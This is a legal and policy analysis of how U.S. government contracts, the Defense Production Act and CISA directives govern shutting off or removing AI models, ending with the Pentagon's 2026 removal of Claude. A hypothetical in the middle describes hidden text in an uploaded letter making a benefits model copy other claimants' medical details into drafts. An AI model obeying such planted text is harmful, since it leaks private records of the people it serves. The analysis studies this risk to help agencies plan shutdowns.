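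Commercial licences often let a vendor cut off a customer that breaks the licence terms. This right may be enforceable under the FAR clause alone, because a licence attached as an addendum takes precedence over the clause's termination paragraph, though not its disputes paragraph.

GSA's version of the clause, in its *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), closes most of this gap. Paragraph (w) adds terms to any commercial licence under the contract, and these override conflicting licence terms. The supplier or licensor may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights "except as allowed by this contract". A supplier or licensor that believes the agency has broken the licence must bring a claim and keep performing in the meantime.

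The exception makes more sense if it refers to rights that the government knowingly agreed to elsewhere in the contract than if it includes suspension rights in the licence. A supplier might argue that the licence is part of the contract, so the contract allows those suspensions, but that reading would leave the rule with almost no effect.

Paragraph (w) also matters when the agency buys through a reseller. The disputes paragraph binds the reseller but not the developer, which can switch the model off. GSA's terms are deemed part of the developer's licence, and they refer to the "licensor" as well as the supplier. But a developer that never agreed to them could still argue that the reseller had no authority to change the developer's licence, so the agreement between the developer and the reseller matters too.

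These terms make usage limits harder to enforce. Suppose the benefits office's licence forbids using the model to reject claims without human review, and the office does so anyway. The developer can bring a legal claim, but it can't suspend access while that claim is pending. It also can't get an injunction against the office unless a statute expressly allows one. It can't tighten the rules on its own either, because any change that reduces the government's rights or the level of service needs both sides' agreement.

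In March 2026 GSA proposed going further with a draft clause for AI systems. According to the law firm Baker Botts, this first draft would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful purpose. It would also have barred models from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", and allowed the government to suspend use over poor performance. GSA has since replaced the draft.

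### What a supplier risks by stopping anyway

A supplier that stops without permission defaults on the contract and risks termination for cause, which can leave it with replacement costs and a damaging entry in its federal record. If the supplier announces plans to withdraw the model, the government can demand adequate assurances of future performance before service stops, and terminate the contract if it gets none.

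The limit on liability in paragraph (p) gives more protection to a supplier that keeps a faulty model running than to one that switches it off, because it covers defects in accepted work but does not mention losses from refusing to deliver. A supplier that disclosed a fault and kept the service going would be fairly well protected, though one that knowingly hid the fault could face a fraud claim.

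The main defence is paragraph (f), on failures beyond the supplier's control. The supplier must also be free of fault or negligence, so the defence depends on why it stopped:

- **A fault in the model.** The developer built the model, so it would struggle to call the fault outside its control. A reseller has a better argument, though the government could reply that the reseller chose the developer.
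- **An objection to a use.** Refusing is a choice, so paragraph (f) does not help. The supplier would have to show that the contract already excluded that use.
- **An order from another part of the government.** This is the strongest case, as with a reseller that cannot deliver a banned model.
- **Lack of money.** The paragraph does not list it, and a company's finances are usually its own responsibility.

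A supplier with a safety concern may have a better argument under paragraph (b), which requires it to offer only services that conform to the contract. If the contract requires accurate letters and the model's letters contain made-up payment amounts, the supplier can argue that it should not deliver the model. It would still have to deliver something that works, so its position would be much stronger if it offered an older version or another model the same day.

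Agencies have reasons to make suppliers keep working, because they build services around a product and a supplier that wanted a higher price could present its demand as a safety concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a military version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, objecting that a mission-critical AI vendor creates uncertainty during operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to restrict withdrawals over a disputed use, but a weaker reason to keep a model running when both sides would agree from the evidence that it is malfunctioning.

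### Who can reach the off switch

A supplier's power to stop also depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can switch it off in minutes, whatever the contract says. If it runs on systems the government controls, the supplier may be unable to switch it off.

Anthropic described the second arrangement in its litigation over the government's decision to call it a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told an appeals court it could not see into or technically control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and that it had no "kill switch". In an earlier declaration for the company, quoted in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Ramasamy wrote that its staff could not log into a military system to disable a model and could not see users' prompts. Anthropic could provide updates only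 if the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, approved them.

Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because it was responding to the accusation that it might sabotage its own product. But its account is specific enough for the Pentagon's engineers to check.

| | Hosted by the supplier | Installed on government-controlled systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off | The supplier or the agency | The agency or its cloud provider |
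| How the supplier learns of a fault | From its own monitoring, if the contract allows it, or from customers | From other customers, its own tests, or a report by the agency |
| How a fix arrives | The supplier applies it | The government and the cloud provider approve it first |
| What happens if the supplier walks away | The service stops | The model keeps running without updates |

An installed model protects the agency from a sudden withdrawal, but its isolation also slows safety fixes. The developer might find a fault in its commercial service, correct it there the same afternoon, and then wait weeks for approval to correct the government's copy.

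### Retirement and insolvency

Developers regularly retire old models, partly because running many versions at once is expensive. Whether they may do so during a government contract depends on how the contract describes the service. A newer model may satisfy a contract for "a language model service", but if the contract specifies a particular version, withdrawing that version is a failure to perform.

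Under GSA's terms, the supplier can best argue that retirement is "allowed by this contract" if the retirement policy was part of the licence at signing. A policy the developer introduces later would probably count as a material change because it reduces the service, so it would need the government's agreement.

Suppose the benefits office's licence allows retirement on 60 days' notice, and the developer gives notice on 27 February 2026. The old model becomes unavailable on 28 April. A replacement from another company takes 200 days, so the office would be without a model for 140 days. If the office instead moves to the same developer's newer version and can reuse the existing security authorisation, it still needs 80 days of testing, 20 more than the notice period. Caseworkers have to test the new version even if the developer considers it an improvement, since the two versions may summarise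 the same medical report differently.

A supplier that runs out of money is harder to hold to its promises. It may be unable to fulfil its duty to proceed because it cannot pay for its computers, and a bankruptcy court can let it abandon contracts it can no longer afford. The contracting officer can ask for adequate assurances at the first signs of trouble, but the standard clause does not require the supplier to volunteer that it is failing. An agency with an installed copy of the model could keep running it while looking for a replacement, as long as the agency's licence remained valid.

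### The Defense Production Act threat

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which might have overridden a supplier's refusal. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the department's terms. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that if it refused, officials might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Act to use its software without its agreement.

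#### What the Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 sets out its main powers to compel companies in Title I. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two kinds of power. The government can make a company fill its orders before anyone else's, which it does regularly, including for software. It can also require a company to accept and perform a contract, and it can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions that the President considers necessary for national defence. Officials used allocation to ration metals during the Korean War, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, found that they have barely used it since.

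According to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), the President must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot be met without significant disruption to the civilian market. This test is awkward for software, because the Pentagon's use of a model does not leave fewer copies for everyone else. The government could reply that the computers running it are in limited supply.

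#### Whether it could compel Anthropic

Lawyers disagreed about what the Pentagon could demand. The milder possible demand was for Anthropic to supply the same model without the contract terms that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government could argue that this changed only the terms of sale, not the product. Anthropic could argue that its limits were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation arguably favoured the government.

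The harsher possibility was an order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, which looks much more like making a new product. Baker notes that some agencies believe they can order products a company does not normally make, but argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. The government could have pointed to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech, a question the courts have not settled.

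Critics stressed that either order would be unusual. In an Associated Press story carried by Courthouse News, an expert named Dodge said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, said the threat was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. Lack of precedent doesn't make an order unlawful, but it means neither side could predict the result with much confidence.

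Under the regulations, a company may reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or perform the service, or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that withdrew an unsafe model from every customer could argue that it no longer supplied that model. Its case would be weaker if it withdrew the model only from the Pentagon and kept selling it to banks.

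Refusing an order outright would have risked criminal penalties under the Act. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which it might have obtained within days. Even if the government's order eventually failed, it could have kept the model running for a while.

#### How the threat ended

The administration never tested the theory and, according to Lawfare, had apparently dropped it by 27 February in favour of the supply-chain designation. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (N.D. Cal. 2026) records that officials ordered agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. Within one week, the government had threatened to force the company to supply its model and then banned its products. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that it was difficult to call a company a security risk while treating its technology as essential.

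The power may not last in its current form. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate's text for part of a stopgap funding bill, moved that date to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the President signed the stopgap law in early September. A separate House bill would extend the Act for five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, disasters and public health emergencies, so a dispute over contract terms would not be enough on its own to invoke it. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill.

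### A serious fault and one day to act

Suppose the benefits office bought its model through a reseller on the GSA schedule, and the developer hosts it. At nine on a Tuesday, the developer confirms that hidden text in an uploaded letter can make the model copy other claimants' medical details into a draft. The developer wants the model off by nine the next morning. The office handles about 2,000 claims a day.

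If the office agrees, there is no legal difficulty. Its administrators can block the model within the hour, and the two sides can sort out the fee of roughly $33,000 a day later. The problem arises if the contracting officer is unreachable, or believes that stopping would do claimants more harm than the fault. The contract then pulls the developer and reseller in different directions:

| Provision | Effect on a one-day shutdown |
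|---|---|
| Conforming services, 52.212-4(b) | Helps, if a model that leaks records falls short of what the contract describes |
| Warranty of fitness, 52.212-4(o) | Helps for the same reason |
| Changes by written agreement, 52.212-4(d) | Helps only if the officer will sign |
| Duty to proceed, 52.212-4(e) | Hinders, once the office disputes the shutdown |
| Ban on suspending rights, GSA's paragraph (w) | Hinders, unless the contract allows a safety suspension |
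| Termination for cause, 52.212-4(m) | Hinders, because the reseller risks default |
| Excusable delays, 52.212-4(f) | Probably no help to the developer, and uncertain help to the reseller |

The standard clause does not require the supplier to warn the office about a dangerous fault, though paragraph (i) does require it to report an overpayment. The clause also sets no deadline for the officer to answer a warning. It does not specify who decides whether a fault is serious enough to justify stopping, or who pays for the overtime when caseworkers go back to reading files by hand. GSA's March draft would have required incident reports within 72 hours, but a report filed at that deadline would have come two days too late for this developer.

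If the developer switches the model off anyway and restores a repaired version on Friday morning, the office loses two days of service worth about $66,000. The officer would normally have to send a cure notice before terminating for cause, and the repaired model might be back before the notice expired. A large developer can therefore probably afford a short, well-documented shutdown, even though it is a breach. A permanent withdrawal is much more expensive, because the reseller could owe the extra cost of a replacement and might try to recover it from the developer.

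A Pentagon office would have stronger means to keep the model running. In a crisis, it could invoke the defense clause on essential services if the contract included it. If the model ran on the Pentagon's own systems in the way Anthropic described, the developer could not switch it off. By nine on Wednesday, the developer could have sent a warning and offered a fix, but the Pentagon would decide whether to stop using the model in the meantime.

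## Earlier orders to remove software from government networks

The Department of Homeland Security can require civilian federal agencies to take a product offline. It did so for Kaspersky antivirus software in 2017, SolarWinds network tools in 2020 and Ivanti remote-access products in 2024. Congress separately banned equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies in a 2018 law. None of these products was an AI model, but these cases help show how quickly agencies can stop using a product they already have.

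### Kaspersky antivirus software

DHS worried that Russian intelligence agencies could compel Kaspersky, a Russian company, to help them spy. The department didn't have to prove that this had happened, because a 2014 law lets it issue compulsory orders, called binding operational directives, to protect federal information from a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk.

*BOD 17-01*, one of the orders now handled by DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave agencies 30 days from 13 September 2017 to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to submit a removal plan, and 90 days to start carrying it out. It set no date for finishing, but agencies had to report every 30 days until the products were gone. Each plan had to list the agency's agreements with Kaspersky, any security functions it would lose, and any replacements it had chosen.

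The directive had no waiver procedure, but it did not cover national security systems, certain defense and intelligence systems, or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. It also provided no funding. DHS acknowledged that compliance might affect budgets and told agencies to consult their chief financial officers.

GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) examined a random sample of 12 agencies. Ten reported having no Kaspersky products. One removed them before its removal plan was due, and the last finished on 6 December 2017, a week before the deadline to start removal. By April 2018, about seven months after the order, all the civilian agencies had told DHS they had no Kaspersky products on their networks. But DHS did not check these reports, partly because its scans could not cover the inside of agencies' networks.

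### SolarWinds Orion

Administrators use Orion, made by the Texas company SolarWinds, to monitor their networks. In December 2020 the government learned that attackers, whom it later identified as Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in Orion's updates. CISA responded on Sunday 13 December with an emergency directive, *ED 21-01*. *ED 21-01* cites 44 U.S.C. 3553(h), which allows DHS to order "any lawful action with respect to the operation of the information system" when there is a substantial threat to an agency's information security. The power extends to systems that contractors run for agencies.

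Agencies had to disconnect or power down the suspect versions of Orion immediately, and their chief information officers had to confirm this by noon on Monday. Wales (2021), then CISA's acting director, testified in *Prevention, Response, and Recovery* that every agency that reported using an affected version had taken it offline within 72 hours. That figure would miss any agency that did not know it had Orion. The response also looks slower given that the attackers' campaign had begun by September 2019. Intruders stole data from nine agencies or moved through their networks.

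Like the Kaspersky order, the directive exempted national security, defense and intelligence systems. Civilian agencies could not get a waiver to keep running an affected version of Orion, even if they considered it essential. By 6 January 2021, 24 days after the order, they could rebuild Orion and turn it back on if a forensic investigation found no further intrusion. They had to update CISA first, change the passwords Orion had used, block it from the public internet, and formally accept the remaining risk. If intruders had gone further, the agency had to keep the affected machines offline until it had consulted CISA.

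Agencies could disconnect Orion cheaply, but DHS spent $93 million in fiscal 2022 alone on recovery and reducing vulnerabilities, according to HSToday. The department's inspector general found that CISA had lacked the staff, secure space and backup communications to respond effectively.

Outsiders can check little of the compliance record. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed how that agency had followed the directive, but SEC OIG's *Final Management Letter* (2021) is only a short public notice that the findings are too sensitive to publish. DoD OIG's *Audit of Department of Defense Components' Response to the SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (2022) is classified, though a redacted version is public, and it covers the Department of Defense, which the directive did not bind.

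### Ivanti remote-access products

Ivanti Connect Secure lets staff reach their agency's network from outside, and Policy Secure controls which users and devices may join it. CISA issued an emergency directive about both on 19 January 2024, using the same power as for Orion. Attackers then found ways around the early mitigations. On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* gave agencies until 11:59 p.m. on 2 February to disconnect every copy of both products.

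The Ivanti directive also had no waiver for essential uses and did not cover defense, intelligence or national security systems. An agency could reconnect the product after resetting it to factory settings, installing a supported version, and replacing its passwords, keys and certificates. It could save its old settings beforehand and reload them afterwards. Ivanti charged nothing for the upgrade and CISA offered technical help, so agencies mainly had to provide staff time. The directive also covered cloud providers that held federal information, according to *Supplemental Direction v2* (2024) from FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services.

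The two-day deadline is stronger evidence of what CISA thought agencies could do than of what they did. CISA had until 1 June 2024 to report to senior officials on agencies' progress and remaining issues, so it probably expected some of the clean-up to take months.

### Section 889 and Chinese equipment

Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 restricts purchasing but sets no date for switching equipment off. Part A bars agencies from buying certain telecommunications and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. GSA notes that this applies even to commercial products and very small purchases. Part B took effect on 13 August 2020, two years after the law passed, and bars agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment. In an example from the law firm Mayer Brown (2022), a contractor becomes ineligible because its office in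 Thailand uses Huawei equipment. GSA warned its buyers that Part B applied to every contract and could disrupt agencies' missions.

This ban did allow waivers. Under FAR 4.2104, an agency head could give an office one extension, to August 2021 at the latest for Part A and August 2022 for Part B. The office needed a compelling reason for the delay and had to describe where the banned equipment was. The Director of National Intelligence could also grant a waiver in the interests of national security. According to the law firm Peckar & Abramson, the Defense Department obtained one until 30 September 2020 for purchases ranging from food and clothing to transportation. In October 2022, Mayer Brown told contractors that the department now had to comply unless it got another waiver. The waiver was originally due to end seven weeks after Part B took effect, but it therefore seems to have lasted about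 two years.

Contractors initially paid the costs of complying, though some could presumably recover the money through higher prices. GSA's *Section 889 Implementation* (2020) lists the cost of removing equipment among the things contractors should plan for. A senior adviser quoted by Devex put the cost to aid groups in the millions of dollars. The U.S. Agency for International Development had waivers for some partners, but an industry representative called them limited and hard to navigate.

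Compliance depends heavily on what contractors report. They must make a reasonable inquiry, state whether they use the equipment, and tell the government if they find any later. A company can do this honestly and still miss some equipment, such as a camera in a rented office.

### Why some removals took days and others years

Officials set shorter deadlines during active attacks, but agencies did not always meet them. In September 2016 DHS gave agencies 45 days to secure firewalls and other network devices that known hacking tools could break into. GAO reports that agencies had fixed about half of the devices after six months and finished in October 2018, roughly two years late. They had to replace large numbers of outdated devices, including some critical to their missions.

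| Product | Reason for urgency | What could take its place | What agencies or contractors lost without it | Who paid first | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Suspected risk | Other antivirus software | Virus protection | Agencies | About 7 months |
| Orion | Active attack | A repaired version, weeks later | A view of their own networks | Agencies | 72 hours to disconnect |
| Ivanti | Active attack | A free upgrade | Remote access | Agencies, mostly in staff time | About 2 days allowed |
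| Network devices | Known hacking tools | New or updated devices | The network connection itself | Agencies | About 2 years |
| Chinese equipment, Part B | Suspected risk | Other manufacturers' equipment | Phones, cameras and networks | Contractors | 2 years, plus waivers |

The most important difference was whether an agency could keep working with the product off. Agencies could still pay benefits and answer letters without Orion, though their administrators could see less of the network. But unplugging a firewall before a new one was in place could cut off the connection staff depended on. The type of order also explains part of the gap, because unplugging a machine is much faster than repairing it.

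Removing Kaspersky's software was easy partly because few agencies used it. Section 889 was much harder to carry out because agencies had to rely on thousands of companies to search their own offices and suppliers.

Cost explains less of the difference in deadlines. Agencies bore most of the cost in both the two-day Ivanti order and the two-year effort on network devices. Cost probably mattered more under section 889, where the government risked losing suppliers that could not afford to replace their equipment in time.

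Suppliers could also delay a change that agencies were willing to make. In 2017 DHS told agencies to turn off an outdated form of encryption in their email. More than 50 agencies used email vendors that gave them no way to do so, and DHS granted a temporary exception seven months after the deadline.

### Offline while the contract continues

CISA's emergency power covers the operation of information systems, so CISA can have a product taken offline without involving a contracting officer. The Orion and Ivanti orders did not tell agencies to terminate contracts, so an agency could disconnect Orion and still have a valid contract for it. Even the Kaspersky directive, which aimed at permanent removal, called for agencies to list their contracts but left the terminations to them.

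Keeping the contract can be useful. Agencies downloaded Ivanti's upgrade from the company's own portal, and an agency that had rushed to terminate its contract might have had trouble getting it. But an agency that keeps its contract still owes any fixed fee, which would cost the benefits office about $790,000 over 24 days.

### How far the comparison carries to an AI model

CISA could probably use its emergency power on an AI model in a civilian agency. A model that copies other claimants' medical details into letters is a threat to information security in the ordinary sense. A model that invents payment amounts is harder to cover, because nobody has broken into anything and no data has leaked. Where the power applies, the agency has to turn the product off first and meet conditions before using it again. OMB's waivers for high-impact AI, by contrast, can let an agency keep using a system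 that lacks a required safeguard.

The exemption for defense and intelligence systems matters more for AI than it did for Kaspersky. CISA could not have used these directives to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems in 2026, or to set conditions for its return.

A short shutdown would be manageable even for an office that depends on its model. If caseworkers read files by hand, the benefits office would fall behind by about 2,000 claims in 72 hours and 16,000 in 24 days. It would not start missing its 60-day limit for ordinary claims until about day 102.

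Returning the model to service would be harder than restoring Orion or an Ivanti device. An administrator can load saved settings into a rebuilt Ivanti device and expect it to behave as before, but caseworkers would need their usual 80 days to test a repaired model. If the developer delivered the repair on day 24, the model would be back on day 104, two days after the office had started to miss its limit. CISA or the office could shorten the testing for a small fix, but would have to rely on the developer's assurance that nothing else had changed.

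For a permanent removal, the Kaspersky timetable is the closer precedent. If the office received such an order on 27 February 2026, it would have to start removing the model by 28 May. It could stop using the model to draft letters then and keep using it for file summaries until the replacement was ready on 15 September, as long as it filed its monthly reports. That timetable would suit a supplier whom officials distrust but have not caught doing harm, though it would be far too slow for a model that was leaking medical records.

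Finding the model could also take longer than finding Kaspersky or Orion. Those products ran as identifiable software on particular machines, whereas an agency may be using a model through a contractor's document tool. During the Orion response, CISA made each agency list its systems in outside data centres and contact the providers. An agency would have to do the same for AI, and ask its providers which models their suppliers use. If the agency copied the Kaspersky directive's exclusion for code inside other companies' products, it could report full compliance while the contractor's tool kept sending claim files to the banned model.

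## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

The Defense Department took longer than any other agency to stop using Claude, although by its own account it had the most reason to stop. President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 gave the department six months. According to the BBC's sources, the military was still using the model in early October, at least five weeks after that deadline. Many civilian agencies had cut it off within days of the order.

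### How Claude became embedded

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which later ruled on the removal, the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The court also wrote that the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners from March 2025, and that GSA and the Pentagon cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data in June 2025.

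The best known of those platforms is Maven, a system from the data-analysis company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports to help officers find targets. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir had built Claude into it. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems in March 2026. A source told CBS that Claude was used mainly to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. The United States was then at war with Iran, and retired Admiral Mark Montgomery said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day with the help of AI. His figure covers the whole targeting effort, so it does not show Claude's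 share of the work.

This arrangement made Claude hard to remove. The Pentagon's contracting officers had to work through a prime contractor for some of the military's use. Engineers also had to find a substitute that worked inside Maven and was cleared for classified data, and no other company's model was running on those systems yet.

### What each side wanted

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, which left little room to exempt one supplier.

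Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be. The company also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The Pentagon can already collect people's social media posts and concealed carry permits, for example, and AI could make that power far more intrusive, as Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) explained.

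The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared, and that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that the two categories had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual cases with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking a task. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they wanted an exception. Anthropic said it had never objected to particular military operations.

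The practical objection is the Pentagon's best argument, because a commander can't wait for a company to respond. But it doesn't explain why the department needed this particular model for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, when Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from.

The official who spoke to Axios said that if the Pentagon cut ties there would "have to be an orderly replacement", and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier. The department could have declined to renew its agreements or terminated them for convenience. Instead, it used a rarely invoked exclusion statute, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment observed.

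### The orders of 27 February

President Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, and Hegseth posted his a little over an hour later. In his post, Trump also demanded help with the handover, writing that Anthropic had "better get their act together, and be helpful during this phase out period" or face civil and criminal consequences. The standard commercial terms would not have required Anthropic to give that help after a termination.

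On 2 March, one business day after the announcements, Michael finished a four-page memorandum on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal decisions on 3 March. One used section 3252, which is limited to national security systems, and the other used section 4713, a broader power available to any agency head. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of this broader power. On 5 March the Pentagon announced that the designation was "effective immediately", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).

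In a memorandum on 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Negotiations continued, and on the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The memo and its exemptions

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave detailed instructions in a memo she sent to senior leaders on 9 March. The memo is dated 6 March according to CBS News, but 5 March according to the District Court. It gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks, and contractors the same time to stop using them on Pentagon work. It also required officials to take the products off the department's purchasing lists and write the ban into current and future contracts. Counting from 6 March, the deadline was 2 September.

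Davies warned that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the department's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". The systems at stake included those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Even so, she allowed exemptions, under four conditions:

- The activity had to be mission-critical and directly support national security operations.
- The office had to show that "no viable alternative exists".
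- It "must submit a comprehensive risk mitigation plan for approval".
- Davies herself had to approve the request, since nobody else could.

The department wrote these conditions itself, since the exclusion statutes contain none. A single approver made sense because Davies could compare requests from across the military and notice if several offices were waiting for the same replacement. But like OMB's waivers for high-impact AI, the second condition favoured offices that had not prepared a fallback. The sentences CBS quotes include neither an end date for exemptions nor a duty to build an alternative.

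It is unclear whether Davies granted any exemptions. Michael did not mention one when he described the state of the migration in September.

The 180-day wind-down is hard to reconcile with the warning of catastrophe. If Anthropic might sabotage its model during a war, six more months of wartime use looks reckless. The Pentagon's best defence is that the danger lay in future versions, since Anthropic could not alter the copies already running on military systems. The department could therefore have refused new versions immediately and kept the old one while it looked for a replacement. But in that case the threat was much less urgent than officials claimed, and refusing updates would have removed most of it.

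### How long the removal took

On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June, more than three months after the order, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.

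On 10 September, eight days after the memo's deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, understood the 90% to refer to classified systems. Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The last 10% may have been the hardest to move, since offices tend to start with what is easiest.

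The BBC then reported that a Pentagon official had confirmed the department had stopped using Claude entirely. But several of the BBC's sources said the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk relayed both statements on 12 October in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order | Days past the memo's deadline |
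|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August | The President's six months run out | 181 | None |
| 2 September | The memo's 180 days run out | 187 | 0 |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% has moved | 195 | 8 |
| 30 September | Michael's target for finishing | 215 | 28 |
| 1 October | Earliest end of use that fits the BBC's sources | 216 | 29 |
| 12 October | Latest date for the Pentagon's confirmation | 227 | 40 |

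If the BBC's sources are right, the department overran its own deadline by 29 to 40 days, or roughly a fifth of the time allowed, and the President's six-month limit by 35 to 46 days. If Michael's forecast came true instead, the overrun was at most 28 days.

The two accounts conflict most over Maven. The BBC's sources described Claude helping to sort satellite images and drone footage and identify possible targets, which is what Maven does. Michael had said that Maven switched away from Claude months before. Both could be right if the department had moved Maven's main functions and left Claude running in a few connected tools. Michael may also have been describing what the department planned more than what it had done, or the sources may have been a few weeks out of date.

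Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, later supported the Pentagon. According to Belfiore, he told CBS in October that the military no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations. Sankar was in a position to know about Maven, but his company also had an interest in pleasing a large customer. He spoke after the switch, so his statement doesn't show when it happened.

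A former defense official told the BBC that models built so deeply into military systems can't simply be unplugged and swapped, and that removing one is painful. This is a simpler explanation for the delay than Anthropic's court victories, which do not account for it. An order in March suspended one of the two designations and may have weakened the memo's deadline, but it expressly let the Pentagon move to other suppliers.

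### Users, training and cost

Michael said that the transition had "been great", and that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He was defending his own decision and gave no survey or test results.

Other officials gave Vincent more mixed accounts of the tools on GenAI.mil. One paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed the platform rather than the loss of Claude, because GenAI.mil could not connect to other software, work inside an inbox or run agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Adding Claude to GenAI.mil would not have fixed those problems, so the complaint is weak evidence of resistance to the removal. Nobody in Vincent's account refused to switch.

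Some retraining took place. In July a task force taught Pacific Fleet sailors to build AI agents, although the official with the Claude subscription still could not build any on GenAI.mil in September. Another official would not look at staff work unless its author had run it through AI at least once, partly to make people learn. Analysts cited by 吳 worried that if the military removed a mature tool and started again with another, it would lose some of what it had learned.

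Michael gave no figure for the cost. A full estimate would have to include months of testing on classified systems, new connections between Maven and the replacement models, and the time staff spend learning to use those models.

Contractors reacted faster than the Pentagon did. Within days, ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Trade associations told the District Court that their members had lost contracts and would have to re-engineer products for the government. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it about the orders. The government later admitted that Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had no basis in statute, so companies that dropped Claude from purely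 private work had paid for a change the government had no authority to require.

### From one model to several

Dispute aside, Michael said, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. OpenAI had signed an agreement with the department around the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. By the end of August, versions of ChatGPT and Grok were available on GenAI.mil, and Michael now wanted several models for classified work as well.

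Having several models would make the next removal easier, provided the department keeps the alternatives connected to systems like Maven. But Hegseth's January instruction requires every supplier to accept the same "any lawful use" term, so a future dispute over that term could set the department against more than one supplier at once.

### Civilian agencies stopped first and asked later

The civilian response began on the evening of the order. The District Court collected the instructions from agencies' own records:

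| Agency | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 27 February |
| State Department | Told staff to cancel everything "ASAP" and remove Anthropic as a subcontractor | From 27 February |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude | 28 February |
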